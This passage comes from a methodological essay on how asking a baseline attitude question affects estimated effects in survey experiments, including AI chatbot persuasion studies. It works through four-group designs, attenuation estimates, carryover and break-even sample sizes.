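Some people have no view on an issue until someone asks. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers on remote policy questions come from people without a real opinion, citing answers that changed between interviews almost as if at random. In a post-only design, such a person forms a first opinion while talking with the chatbot, whereas a baseline question prompts an opinion beforehand that the chatbot then has to displace. The baseline question should therefore reduce the measured effect, mainly on obscure issues. But this depends on people keeping the new opinion, and one made up five minutes earlier may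 be easy to give up. Stating it repeatedly could strengthen it. Downing, Judd and Brauer found in 1992 that repeated expression made attitudes more extreme, and Roese and Olson found in 1994 that it made them seem more important to the people who held them.

### An invitation to revise

Asking the same question again can encourage people to change their answer. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to say no more than is needed. Someone who hears a question twice, with arguments in between, may therefore conclude that the repeated question is about what the arguments have changed. Participants may also use the second answer to say that the chatbot argued well, even though the question is only about the policy. In 2011, the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker called this response substitution, where people answer the question they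 would like to answer instead of the one they were asked.

This would exaggerate the effect, because control participants also see the repeated question but have heard nothing on the issue that would give them a reason to revise. The mechanism requires people to notice the repetition and see the conversation as the reason for it, but unlike an experimenter demand effect, it doesn't require them to guess which answer the researchers hope for.

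Participants who notice that a question is repeated can understate or overstate how much their attitude changed. If both reactions are common, they may largely cancel out, so the first question could influence individual answers even when the average bias is small.

### The Solomon four-group design

A pre-post experiment cannot reveal this bias on its own, because all its participants have answered the baseline question. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that also randomizes whether people answer it. With the changes from the earlier example combined, so that the question adds 3 points to everyone's answer and takes 2 away from treated participants, the four groups would average:

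| | Persuasive conversation | Control | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline question | 63 | 55 | 8 |
| No baseline question | 62 | 52 | 10 |

The bias is the difference between the two estimated effects,

bias = (63 − 55) − (62 − 52) = −2 points.

Grouping the same four numbers by column gives the same result. The baseline question raised the treated group's answers by 1 point and the control group's by 3, and 1 − 3 = −2. Comparing only the two treated groups would be misleading, because the one that was asked the baseline question scored higher (63 versus 62) even though the question reduced the estimated effect.

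In a regression, the model is

second answer = a + τT + πP + βTP + error,

where T is 1 for treated participants and P is 1 for those who answered the baseline question. Here τ is the effect without a baseline question (10), π is the question's effect on the control group (3) and β is the bias (−2). Campbell and Stanley recommended an equivalent analysis of the second answers alone. Change scores won't work, because half the participants have no first answer. If the question turns out not to matter, researchers can go back to the groups that have baseline answers and adjust for them to gain precision.

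The design measures only the bias that comes from asking first. If participants in both rows overstate their agreement to please the researchers, both estimates can be too high even though they match.

### Why the bias is hard to detect

The bias is a difference between two estimates, each with its own random error. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the standard errors from the earlier example apply, 1.58 points without a baseline answer and 0.95 with regression adjustment. The errors of independent estimates combine as squares, so the standard error of the bias is

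√(1.58² + 0.95²) = 1.84 points.

The 95% confidence interval then extends 3.6 points in each direction, so a study with 2,000 participants could easily miss a bias that shrinks a 10-point effect to 8 points.

The study would need about 3,300 people per group, or roughly 13,300 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that 2-point bias. A post-only experiment needs about 200 people in total for the same chance of detecting the 10-point effect itself. The study has to be 68 times as large for three reasons. The bias is one fifth of the effect, which multiplies the required group size by 25. The second estimate's random error multiplies it by another 1.36, and having four groups instead of two doubles the total.

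In an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, Jordan and colleagues told some participants that foreign aid makes up around 1% of the federal budget. In the post-only design, this raised support for foreign aid by 8.9 points on a 0–100 scale, more than six times its standard error. The effect was 2.3 points smaller when they also asked for a baseline answer, but that difference had a standard error of 1.5 points, so they could not rule out that the true bias was zero.

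### Early studies of pretest sensitization

Researchers called the unequal effect pretest sensitization, a term implying that a first test makes people more responsive. The early evidence did not support this. Campbell and Stanley cited nine publications from 1947 to 1960 that had found no such effect, and two from 1949 in which the pretest seemed to weaken the treatment's effect. Those two were Solomon's own experiment on teaching spelling and research by Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield on persuasive films.

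This record only slightly favors the view that a pretest weakens a treatment's effect. Campbell and Stanley pointed out that Solomon taught each group in his spelling experiment in a single session, so a joke or an interruption in one room could have produced a difference that looked like an effect of the pretest. The null results are also weak evidence that pretests cause no bias, unless the studies were far larger than usual for the time.

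Robert Lana, an author of three of the nine publications with null results, found an interaction in a later experiment. In *The Inhibitory and Enhancing Influence of Pretest Commitment*, Calabrese and Lana (1974) used a variation of the four-group design with 60 participants to compare two explanations for pretest effects, commitment to a first answer and guesses about the experiment. As they had predicted, the effect of the pretest depended on the type of communication that followed. But with 60 people divided evenly among four groups, the estimated bias would have a standard error of about 13 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25. Only a very large interaction, or one overestimated by chance, would be detectable in a sample that small.

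Campbell and Stanley considered attenuation less harmful than exaggeration, since they thought false positives were the bigger problem in the literature. They still usually preferred post-only designs to pre-post designs, because in most research the extra effort of a pretest outweighed the precision it added. This reason is much weaker in online experiments, where a baseline question takes a few seconds.

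## Experiments that compare post-only and pre-post designs

Online panels have made it affordable to test for this bias on thousands of people. Since 2021, three teams of political scientists have randomly assigned participants to answer a question once or repeatedly and compared the estimated effects. One team found no significant bias, another found that repeated questions made arguments look more persuasive, and the third found that repeated questions shrank effects by about a fifth. The treatments were short texts, such as a fact, an argument or a different wording of the question, and none of the experiments used AI.

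Some of the experiments used a pre-post design. Others used a within-subject design, in which every participant receives both versions of the treatment in random order and answers questions after each one.

### Six studies without significant bias

Clifford and colleagues compared the designs in six studies, two with students and four with online volunteers. In one study, participants read a favorable or an unfavorable message about genetically modified organisms (GMOs). In another, some learned that Democrats tended to support importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tended to oppose it. Participants who were asked the same question twice answered it at opposite ends of the survey. Across the six studies, the estimated effects did not differ significantly between designs, and the designs that asked twice were much more precise. The team recommended using them whenever possible.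 By January 2025, 88 other studies had cited this work to justify asking twice.

But six studies of this size could easily have missed a moderate bias. Jordan and colleagues later collected nearly ten times as many observations, and their estimate of the average bias had a standard error equal to 4% of the treatment effect. With a tenth of the data, the standard error would be roughly 13%, and a real 20% attenuation would be statistically significant only about one time in three.

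Researchers can also look for bias inside a single within-subject experiment. The danger there is carryover, meaning that the first version of the treatment influences the answer to the second. Suppose a change of wording shifts answers by 20 points when people see their first version and by only 12 points when they see their second. An analysis that combines both rounds gives 16 points, which is 20% too low. In general,

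combined estimate = τ + δ/2,

where τ is the effect in the first round and δ is the second-round effect minus the first-round effect, here −8.

*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how hard it is to detect such a gap. It reanalyzes a study by Clifford and colleagues in which people rated government spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. The wording changed support by 0.289 scale points in the first round alone (standard error 0.070) and by 0.278 points in both rounds combined (standard error 0.033). These estimates are close, and a test for carryover detected none. But the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was at least 0.34 points, which is larger than the whole effect. To illustrate the problem, Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had seen "welfare" first,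 and the test still detected no carryover.

The choice of design is much less likely to change an effect's direction than its size. In eight papers with significant results, Liu and Zhang found that the estimates from the two designs differed by an average of 35% of the combined estimate, ignoring the sign of the difference. On average, the difference would have had to reach 117% to make those results insignificant.

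### Larger effects when people answer after each argument

In *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, McDonald and Hanmer (2023) found that repeated-measures designs can exaggerate effects. They ran two online studies with about 2,000 Americans each, one on making Washington, D.C. a state and one on letting the government negotiate drug prices. In the post-only version, a control group gave its opinion without reading an argument, and two other groups each read one argument before giving theirs. In the repeated-measures version, everyone gave an opinion, read an argument, answered again, read an opposing argument, and answered a third time. The order of the arguments was random.

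The table shows how much each argument changed support, measured as the percentage of people in favor. Most AI studies instead measure agreement in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Argument | Post-only | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 | +9.5 |
| D.C. officials have had corruption scandals | −2.2 | −9.2 |
| Price negotiations could limit access to new drugs | −23 | −51 |

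A fourth argument, that negotiations could save people money, had little effect in either version, probably because about 95% of people already supported them.

The statehood results are weak evidence of a difference between the designs. With about 400 people per group, the post-only estimates have 95% confidence intervals of about ±7 points, and neither difference was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.31 for taxes and 0.07 for corruption). The evidence from the drug price experiment is much stronger (p < 0.01). The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organization, had earlier found a drop of more than 50 points for the same argument, also with repeated questions.

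In the repeated version, nobody answered the question again without reading an argument, so the measured change could include drift that the arguments didn't cause. Clifford and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues instead compared randomly assigned groups or, in their within-subject experiments, randomized which version came first. This difference is important, but drift alone can't explain the statehood results. If answering again raised everyone's support by 4 points, the tax argument would appear to raise support by 9.6 points instead of 5.6, and the corruption argument would appear to raise it by 1.8 points instead of lowering it by 2.2. But in the repeated version, the tax argument appeared to raise support by more and the corruption argument appeared to lower it by more.

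Asking again immediately is probably not the whole explanation either. Jordan and colleagues also placed some questions back to back and found results similar to those when several minutes separated the questions.

A more likely explanation is that people answered the same question three times, with a new argument before the second and third answers. They could easily have taken the question to be about how good the latest argument was, which Gal and Rucker call response substitution. McDonald and Hanmer discuss this possibility, along with a wish to be agreeable. If people had added up the arguments, the first would still have influenced them after they read the opposing one, making the second argument's measured effect smaller. Comparison with a control group that answered three times without arguments would remove drift but not this exaggeration.

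Most AI experiments ask about the issue only once after a single conversation, so they are more like the pre-post studies. But the drug price result shows that asking twice does not always make effects look smaller.

### Attenuation in eighteen comparisons

Jordan and colleagues repeated four of the six studies by Clifford and colleagues and added two others. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 13,163 American adults. About 4,000 came from AmeriSpeak, which recruits randomly selected households, and the rest came from the volunteer panels Prolific and Lucid. Each person took part in all six experiments, with two randomly chosen to be post-only and the other four using repeated questions.

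Three experiments used a pre-post design to test the effects of the fact about foreign aid spending, the party positions on drug imports, and the messages about GMOs. The other three were within-subject experiments on question wording. They compared "assistance to the poor" with "welfare", affirmative action for women with affirmative action for racial minorities, and an opioid treatment clinic two miles away with one a quarter of a mile away.

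The table gives the estimated effects in points on a 0–100 scale, with the post-only estimate before the arrow and the repeated estimate after it. For drug imports, the effect is how much the party positions widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 8.9 → 6.5 | 11.1 → 6.8 | 6.3 → 5.6 |
| Drug imports | 12.5 → 5.5 | 9.6 → 7.2 | 11.0 → 7.7 |
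| GMOs | 16.2 → 12.9 | 18.0 → 16.2 | 14.4 → 12.4 |
| Poverty spending | 20.2 → 15.9 | 16.5 → 11.0 | 16.9 → 13.5 |
| Affirmative action | 9.5 → 7.9 | 9.4 → 5.3 | 9.4 → 7.9 |
| Opioid clinic | 11.3 → 10.1 | 7.1 → 12.6 | 4.7 → 5.0 |

The repeated design gave a smaller estimate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Only five of those 16 differences were individually significant, so a single experiment could easily have missed the bias. But if the comparisons were independent and the two designs gave the same results on average, 16 or more of the differences would be in the same direction only about once in 760 times.

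Jordan and colleagues estimate an average attenuation of 20% across all 18 comparisons (95% CI: 11.5% to 28.5%). For the nine pre-post comparisons, the type closest to AI persuasion experiments, they estimate 21% (CI: 9.7% to 32.2%).

One result was an outlier: on Prolific, the repeated design raised the effect of the clinic's distance by 77%. (The 2025 draft attributes this outlier to the drug import experiment in one passage, but its table of results shows that it was the clinic.) Excluding it changes the within-subject estimate from 15% attenuation (not significant) to 23% (significant). A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the other 17 results vary no more than expected from random error. The data therefore give little sign that attenuation differs across these topics or panels, although moderate differences could go undetected with standard errors this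 large.

The *American Political Science Review* published a revised version in 2026 under the title *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. The main finding is the same, and Liu and Zhang cite the published article for an attenuation of roughly 20%. The revised abstract is a little more cautious, recommending repeated measures for "many" practical applications, where the 2025 draft favored them for "most".

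Twice as many people answered the repeated versions, so the team drew samples of equal size from both designs before comparing their standard errors. The repeated design reduced the standard error by a median of 49%, and by at least 31% in every comparison. The median reduction was 41% in the pre-post experiments and 58% in the within-subject experiments. By the earlier formula for regression adjustment, a 41% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between first and second answers.

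### Tests of the cause

Jordan and colleagues had expected more bias when the two questions were close together, but the estimated effect was slightly smaller when the questions were farther apart. They also checked whether the bias rose or fell sharply at particular distances and found no consistent pattern. Most participants finished the survey in 5 to 10 minutes, so these results do not show what happens when days or weeks separate the answers.

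Experience with surveys could also matter, because frequent survey takers may be used to repeated questions but may also be better at guessing what a study is about. The median AmeriSpeak participant had completed two surveys in the past month, compared with at least 30 on Prolific. Within each panel, the team compared people above and below the median number of surveys. The less experienced half showed more attenuation on AmeriSpeak, while the more experienced half showed more on Prolific. Random error could explain both differences. Dividing people by the number of survey companies they worked with also showed no clear pattern.

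As noted earlier, the attenuation was 54% among people who correctly reported whether their opinion had changed and 2% among the others. The team warned against conditioning on recall because the treatment influences who answers the memory question correctly. In the treated groups, 33.9% of reports were wrong, compared with 29.3% in the control groups.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a message raises the answers of 30 out of 100 treated people by 20 points, for an average effect of 6 points, and asking first causes no bias. Nobody in the control group changes their answer. Everyone whose answer stayed the same correctly says so, but only 40% of those who changed notice it, close to the 39% in the actual data. The accurate treated group then consists of 70 people who did not change and 12 who did. Their average change is 12 × 20 / 82 = 2.9 points, and the accurate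 control group's is zero. The effect among accurate people therefore appears 51% smaller than the true effect, even though asking first did not reduce it.

The sorting could therefore produce a figure close to 54% by itself. The foreign aid experiment on AmeriSpeak shows signs of this. The estimated effect was 3.6 points among people who answered the memory question accurately and 12.1 among those who didn't, compared with 8.9 in the post-only design. If the question only separated people who felt consistency pressure from people who didn't, the effect in the inaccurate group should have been close to 8.9.

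Comparing whole panels avoids some of this problem because it doesn't group participants by their answers. Participants correctly described their own change in 78% of cases on Prolific, 68% on AmeriSpeak and 60% on Lucid. If accurate memory caused the attenuation, Prolific should show the most, but the attenuation in the pre-post experiments was 23% on Prolific, 26% on AmeriSpeak and 16% on Lucid. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a role for memory, but they provide little support for it.

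The experiments show that asking participants about their attitudes before the treatment reduced the measured effects, but not how much consistency pressure, priming, and participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted each contributed. Jordan and colleagues note that these influences may work in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

### When the biased design is closer to the truth

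A pre-post estimate that is somewhat too low on average can still be closer to the true effect than an unbiased post-only estimate with a lot of random error. One way to compare the two designs is by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true effect. It equals the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

Let τ be the true effect, SE the standard error of the post-only estimate, k the share of the effect that disappears when researchers ask first, and r the correlation between the two answers. The mean squared errors are

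- post-only: SE²
- pre-post with regression adjustment: (kτ)² + (1 − r²)SE².

The pre-post error is smaller when (kτ)² < r²SE², which means

τ/SE < r/k.

If asking first halves the standard error, r is about 0.87, because √(1 − 0.87²) is about 0.5. With k = 0.20, the break-even point is 0.87/0.20, or about 4.3, so the pre-post design gives the closer estimate unless the effect is more than about 4.3 times the post-only standard error. An effect that large would be easy to detect even without a baseline question.

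For two groups of n people each and answers with a standard deviation of s, the break-even group size is

n = 2(rs/(kτ))².

Suppose s is 27 points. For an effect of 9.4 points, the average that Hackenburg and his co-authors found for AI conversations, the break-even point is about 310 people per group. For a difference of 1.6 points between two AI models, it is about 10,700 per group. This second figure assumes that asking first reduces both models' effects by 20%, which also reduces the difference between them by 20%.

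The next table shows the typical error in points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error.

| People per group | Post-only, either effect | Pre-post, effect of 9.4 | Pre-post, effect of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.82 | 2.68 | 1.94 |
| 310 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 1.97 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| 10,700 | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.37 |

For the 9.4-point effect, the error of the pre-post design hardly falls once each group has more than 1,000 people, because nearly all of it is the 1.88-point bias. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% confidence interval is only ±1.2 points wide and contains the true effect about one time in eight. Liu and Zhang show the same problem in within-subject experiments, where a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value. Hackenburg and his co-authors used 6,686 conversations to estimate GPT-4o's effect, so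 a 20% attenuation would distort their estimate far more than random error would.

The pre-post design is better at detecting whether there is an effect at all. If it reduces the estimate to 80% and the standard error to 50% of their post-only values, the ratio of estimate to standard error becomes 1.6 times as large, which is equivalent to having about 2.6 times as many participants. With the standard error halved, the post-only design would be more sensitive only if asking about attitudes before the treatment reduced the estimate by more than half.

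Jordan and colleagues compared the two designs in 100,000 simulated experiments. With an effect of 0.20 SD and about 400 participants in total, the post-only design detected the effect 52% of the time and the repeated design 89% of the time. The average error was 0.079 SD for the post-only design and 0.052 SD for the repeated design. With about 1,600 participants, the average errors were nearly identical, at 0.040 and 0.041 SD.

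In the larger simulation, the effect was four times the post-only standard error, so the formula above would still slightly favor the pre-post design. The simulation's result differs because Jordan and colleagues averaged the absolute errors, while the formula uses squared errors. Squaring gives more weight to large errors, which are more common in the post-only design. With absolute errors, the break-even ratio is about 3.9 instead of 4.3.

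They recommend the post-only design when researchers need the exact size of a large effect and can afford a large sample. They also suggest considering it for very sensitive topics, where measuring attitudes before the treatment might increase the pressure to give an acceptable answer, though they did not test such topics.

### How far the break-even point can move

The calculation assumes that the two groups are the same size, that their answers are equally spread, and that the post-only estimate is unbiased. It also treats the effect on people who have not recently answered the question as the true effect.

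The attenuation estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11.5% to 28.5%. At those two limits, the break-even size for a 9.4-point effect is about 940 and 150 people per group, respectively. Using only the pre-post experiments, with 21% attenuation and a correlation of 0.81, gives about 240 people per group for the 9.4-point effect and 8,400 for the 1.6-point difference. A higher correlation raises the break-even ratio only a little. Since r can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/k, which is 5 when the attenuation is 20%.

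The formula also assumes that small effects shrink by the same percentage as large ones. Jordan and colleagues chose experiments with large known effects because attenuation is hard to detect in small ones. The smallest post-only effect in their data was 4.7 points, so the figure for a 1.6-point difference is an extrapolation. If asking first reduced that difference by a fixed 1 point instead of by a percentage, the bias would be about three times as large as assumed, and the break-even size would fall to about 1,100 people per group.

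Finally, the calculation assumes that adding the baseline question does not reduce the number of participants. Diaz and Rossiter (2026), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, point out that the usual claims of greater precision depend on this assumption. With a correlation of 0.87, a study would have to lose three quarters of its participants before the pre-post estimate became less precise than the post-only one. With a correlation of 0.5, losing a quarter would be enough.

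## What changes when the treatment is an AI conversation

The experiments that compared asking once with asking twice used treatments that take about a minute to read. AI conversations last much longer, and participants write as well as read. The persuasive conversations on policy in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lasted a median of 14 minutes.

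A search found no AI persuasion experiments that randomized whether participants were asked the baseline question, though one may exist. There is therefore only indirect evidence on whether asking it first also shrinks the effects of AI conversations, and most of that evidence concerns single features of these conversations.

### Writing out reasons before the chat

In the 2025 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, every participant rated the policy and then explained the rating in a text box before the conversation. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes a similar procedure with 514 participants, who gave and explained their opinion on government spending before talking with a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to "reassess" that opinion, wording that could encourage them to change it.

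Explaining an opinion in writing could make people harder to persuade, because the arguments for it are fresh in their minds and they have more to take back. It could also make them easier to persuade, if they notice while writing that they have few good reasons for it.

In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) tested how giving reasons for a view affects later answers when nobody argues against it. They recruited 2,243 Americans and asked most of them to use seven-point scales to rate two policies, higher tariffs and a way for undocumented immigrants to stay legally. One group only gave ratings. Another also answered "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" in a text box. A third had a short interview with an AI system instructed to probe for reasons without asking leading questions. After some questions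 about personality and politics, everyone in these groups rated the policies again.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of people who changed their rating was than in the group that gave no reasons. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Text box | +6 (2 to 11) | +3 (−1 to 7) |
| AI interview | +13 (9 to 18) | +8 (4 to 11) |

People who gave reasons were more likely to change their first answer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if giving reasons mainly tied them to it. Ratings also moved slightly away from the middle of the scale, by the equivalent of about 1 point on a 0–100 scale for both policies after the AI interview. The shift after the text box was smaller, and the intervals included zero.

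Nobody in this experiment heard an opposing argument, so it can't show whether people who have just written down their reasons resist one better. Both groups in the 2025 persuasion studies wrote reasons, so the estimate is biased only if the writing changes how people respond to the chatbot. In this experiment, writing reasons made opinions slightly more extreme, which may make them harder to move, and answers slightly less stable, which may make them easier to move. Because both effects were small, the text box probably adds little to any effect of the baseline rating itself.

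### When the model sees the baseline answer

Normally a baseline question can affect only the person who answers it. In some AI studies the answer also goes to the model, which can use it to choose its arguments, so the measurement becomes part of the treatment.

In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues added some participants' baseline scores and written reasons to the model's instructions. In later studies, they used this information and details such as age and party to train models or to select the most persuasive replies. Personalization raised the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 pp (95% CI: 0.22 to 0.64), and no method raised it by more than 1 pp in any study. If half of the conversations were personalized, personalization would add about 0.2 pp to the overall average effect of 9.4 pp.

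Everyone in this comparison had answered the baseline question, so the 0.43 pp is the effect of passing the answer to the model and doesn't measure the effect of asking the question. An experiment that randomized the baseline question would have to separate these effects. Participants in the post-only groups have no answer to pass on, so if the model saw everyone else's answers, personalization would offset part of any attenuation from asking the question. Researchers can avoid this by withholding the answers from the model.

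Sometimes the baseline answer also determines which side the model takes. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against each participant's own position on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. A single-session experiment with this treatment cannot be post-only, because researchers must measure each participant's position before the model can argue against it. They could instead measure it in a survey some weeks earlier, which participants would remember less well.

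### Stating a position during the chat

Participants who aren't asked a baseline question may still commit themselves to an opinion once the chat begins. For example, under a prompt called deep canvassing, the models in the 2025 studies drew out the user's views before arguing. People who read a short text don't state their views as they read, so only the baseline question can commit them. Chat participants may state a position with or without a baseline question, in which case the question should make less difference. This is a reason to expect less attenuation in AI experiments than in experiments with short texts.

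Deep canvassing was significantly less persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Argyle and colleagues found a similar result for motivational interviewing, in which the model asked people about their own thoughts and offered no new arguments. It was often the weakest of their four treatments and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. Both results could mean that stating a view makes people harder to persuade. But the weaker effects could also be due to a lack of facts, since both methods leave less room for them, and in the 2025 studies the prompts that produced more factual claims were more persuasive.

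Talking about an issue can also change opinions without any arguments from the other side. In a fourth group, Austin and colleagues placed the AI interview before the first rating. Support for letting undocumented immigrants stay was 0.35 points higher than in the other groups (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), or almost 6 points on a 0–100 scale. Opinions on tariffs did not shift. The interview may not be the only cause, because this group also read a sentence asking them to summarize their thoughts now that they had discussed the issue.

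If the control group talks about dogs or travel, any attitude shift that comes from participants putting their own views into words counts as part of the persuasive effect. That is correct when a study measures the effect of the whole conversation, but it overstates the effect of the AI's arguments. Frantzi and colleagues came closer to isolating the AI's contribution by having control participants record their own views in audio.

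### The same questions a few minutes later

A 14-minute conversation puts more time between the two ratings than the entire survey usually took in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues. Participants should therefore find it harder to remember their first rating, although longer gaps did not reduce the attenuation in those experiments.

On the other hand, fifteen minutes of arguments makes it more obvious why the question is being asked again. Participants may therefore be more likely to use the second rating to give the arguments credit, as may have happened in McDonald and Hanmer's experiments. This would make the estimate too high.

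Researchers can make the first rating less memorable by collecting it alongside others. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants rated statements on six economic topics, debated one of the statements with an AI system for three rounds, and then rated only that statement again. Participants couldn't tell from the first questionnaire which topic they would debate, though the purpose of the last question was probably still clear.

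The baseline question can also contaminate the control group. People who have just rated an immigration policy may bring it up in a chat meant to be neutral. If the chatbot gives them arguments about it, the difference between the groups shrinks. Assigning control participants a fixed subject, such as travel in *DeliberationBench*, makes this less likely.

### AI studies that ask only afterwards

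AI studies measure persuasion both by comparing groups and by comparing people's answers before and after. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which a single message written by GPT-4 raised support for a policy, compared with a group that read no message. In another experiment, by Durmus and colleagues, people rated their stance from 1 to 7, read a short argument and rated it again. The two experiments used different issues and scales, and both used written messages, so we can learn little about conversations from them.

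Argyle and colleagues used both kinds of measurement in the same experiments, with 3,681 Americans in total. Participants answered three questions about the policy before and after the treatment, but said only afterwards whether they would vote for a candidate who held the position the AI had argued for. The treatments moved policy attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, and the effects on willingness to vote for such a candidate were similar in size.

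This might suggest that asking twice did little harm, but it is not a test of the design. Everyone who answered the voting question had already reported an attitude on the issue, and might have wanted to vote in line with it. The two questions also measure different things. If candidate choice is naturally harder to move than policy opinion, attenuation of the policy measure could make the effects look equal. (The charity donations in the last of the 2026 studies have the same limitation, because participants had already rated their willingness to donate.)

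Comparing post-only studies with pre-post studies would not settle the matter either. Argyle and colleagues and the 2025 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues both measured attitudes twice, but the average effects were 2.5 to 4 pp in the former and 9.4 pp in the latter. The studies differed in country, issues, models, prompts and conversation length, and the AI always argued against the participant's position only in the study by Argyle and colleagues. Effects differ by a factor of two or more even between studies with the same basic design, so the comparison could not detect a bias of a fifth.

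The two teams also disagree about whether conversation helps. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage over a single message, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, with effects of roughly 10.1 and 7.2 points. If asking about attitudes before treatment reduced the effect of the message by 20% but left the effect of the conversation unchanged, the true effect of the message would be 9.0 points, and the advantage of conversation would be only 13%. Even comparisons within a single study therefore depend on whether the results from short texts carry over to conversations.

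### What a 20% attenuation would mean

If the average attenuation of about 20% found with short texts also applied to AI conversations, the 9.4 pp effect would correspond to

9.4 / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 11.8 pp.

This figure illustrates how much the design could matter and should not be treated as a corrected estimate. The experiments in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* involved no conversations. The baseline question may have less effect on participants who state their views in the chat anyway, which would bring the figure closer to 9.4 pp. If the repeated question mostly invites people to credit the chatbot's arguments, the correction has the wrong sign. If it inflated the measured effect by 20%, for example, the true effect would be 9.4 / 1.20, or about 7.8 pp.

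The baseline question distorts comparisons between persuaders less, provided that it shrinks all effects by the same percentage. In the first of the 2026 studies, AI systems were 4.6 pp more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. If the question shrinks effects by 20%, the true lead would be about 5.8 pp, but the ratio of the AI's effect to the debaters' would be the same.

A direct test is feasible. An experiment with four equal groups would need about 2,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9.4 and 11.8 pp, assuming an SD of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers. The total of roughly 9,700 is about half the 19,812 participants in the smallest of the three 2025 studies.

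### Several conversations with the same person

Many AI studies also let people take part more than once. The 2026 studies analyzed 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, an average of 2.7 each, but this varied widely by study. The donation study allowed only one session per person, while in the three studies of policy attitudes 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, about four each.

Within each study, every session was about a different issue, so participants did not hear the same case argued repeatedly. But other effects can carry over from one conversation to the next. Participants may get tired or become wary of a partner who seems to want something. They also learn that they will be asked for the same rating again after the chat, so only their first baseline rating is given without that knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought their partner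 was human, because the question could have affected later conversations.

The carryover gap δ from within-subject experiments can also arise when people have several conversations, and Liu and Zhang show where it comes from. In the simplest case, each person has one persuasive and one neutral conversation, in random order. Let a be the average amount by which a neutral first conversation shifts the answer given after the second conversation, and let b be the same for a persuasive first conversation. People whose second conversation is persuasive had a neutral one before it, and the other way round. The differences between the groups are

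- first round: τ
- second round: (τ + a) − b = τ + δ, where δ = a − b
- average of both rounds: τ + δ/2.

If a persuasive first conversation raises agreement with the next statement by 3 points and a neutral one has no effect, δ is −3 and the combined estimate is 1.5 points too low. If both kinds of conversation raise agreement by 3 points, δ is zero and the combined estimate is correct. Pooling the rounds therefore requires only that any carryover be equal, on average, after the two kinds of conversation.

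By the same reasoning, Liu and Zhang think a design is easier to defend when everyone has the same first exposure. Pre-post designs meet this condition because everyone first answers the same baseline question. That question could plausibly have the same average effect on later answers in the treated and control groups. But Jordan and colleagues found attenuation in their pre-post experiments, which is a reason not to assume this.

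Unlike the two-conversation case, the 2026 studies randomized participants again in every session, so people in a persuasive third conversation had on average the same earlier experiences as people in a neutral one. A general shift, such as a greater inclination to agree, appears in both groups and cancels out when comparing them. Participants also gave a new baseline answer each time, which captures much of any shift that has already happened.

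But a change in the effect itself does not cancel out. If the effect were 14 points in the first conversation and fell by 1 point in each later one, the average over four conversations would be 12.5 points, lower than the 14-point effect on someone new to such studies. The regression used by Hackenburg and colleagues includes the number of earlier conversations as a single term for all groups, so it can correct for a drift in answers that all groups share, but not for a change in the effect.

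The regression also includes a term for each participant, to account for people who tend to give high or low answers throughout, so it relies partly on comparing the same person's persuasive and neutral conversations. The formula with half the gap applies to that part, though probably only weakly, because the baseline answers already account for most of the differences between people.

The AI's advantage over human persuaders also held in participants' first sessions, when nothing could have carried over from an earlier conversation in the same study. This is better evidence for that advantage than for the exact size of the AI's effect against the control group, because wariness or fatigue could reduce both persuaders' effects and still leave the AI ahead.

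### Why testing for carryover does not help

Researchers often test whether the gap δ is zero, then pool all rounds if the gap is not significant and use only the first round if it is. Liu and Zhang show that this procedure is unreliable.

The test is usually too weak to detect a gap between the two rounds' estimated effects. The estimated gap contains the random error of both rounds, and these errors tend to add up. Someone who gives high answers to everything raises the treated group's average in one round and the control group's in the other, which pushes the two estimated effects in opposite directions. In the experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", the standard error of the gap was 1.71 times that of the first-round effect. The gap is also likely to be smaller than the effect that caused it. A study large enough to detect the gap reliably could therefore detect the effect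 from its first round alone, and would have little need to pool the two rounds.

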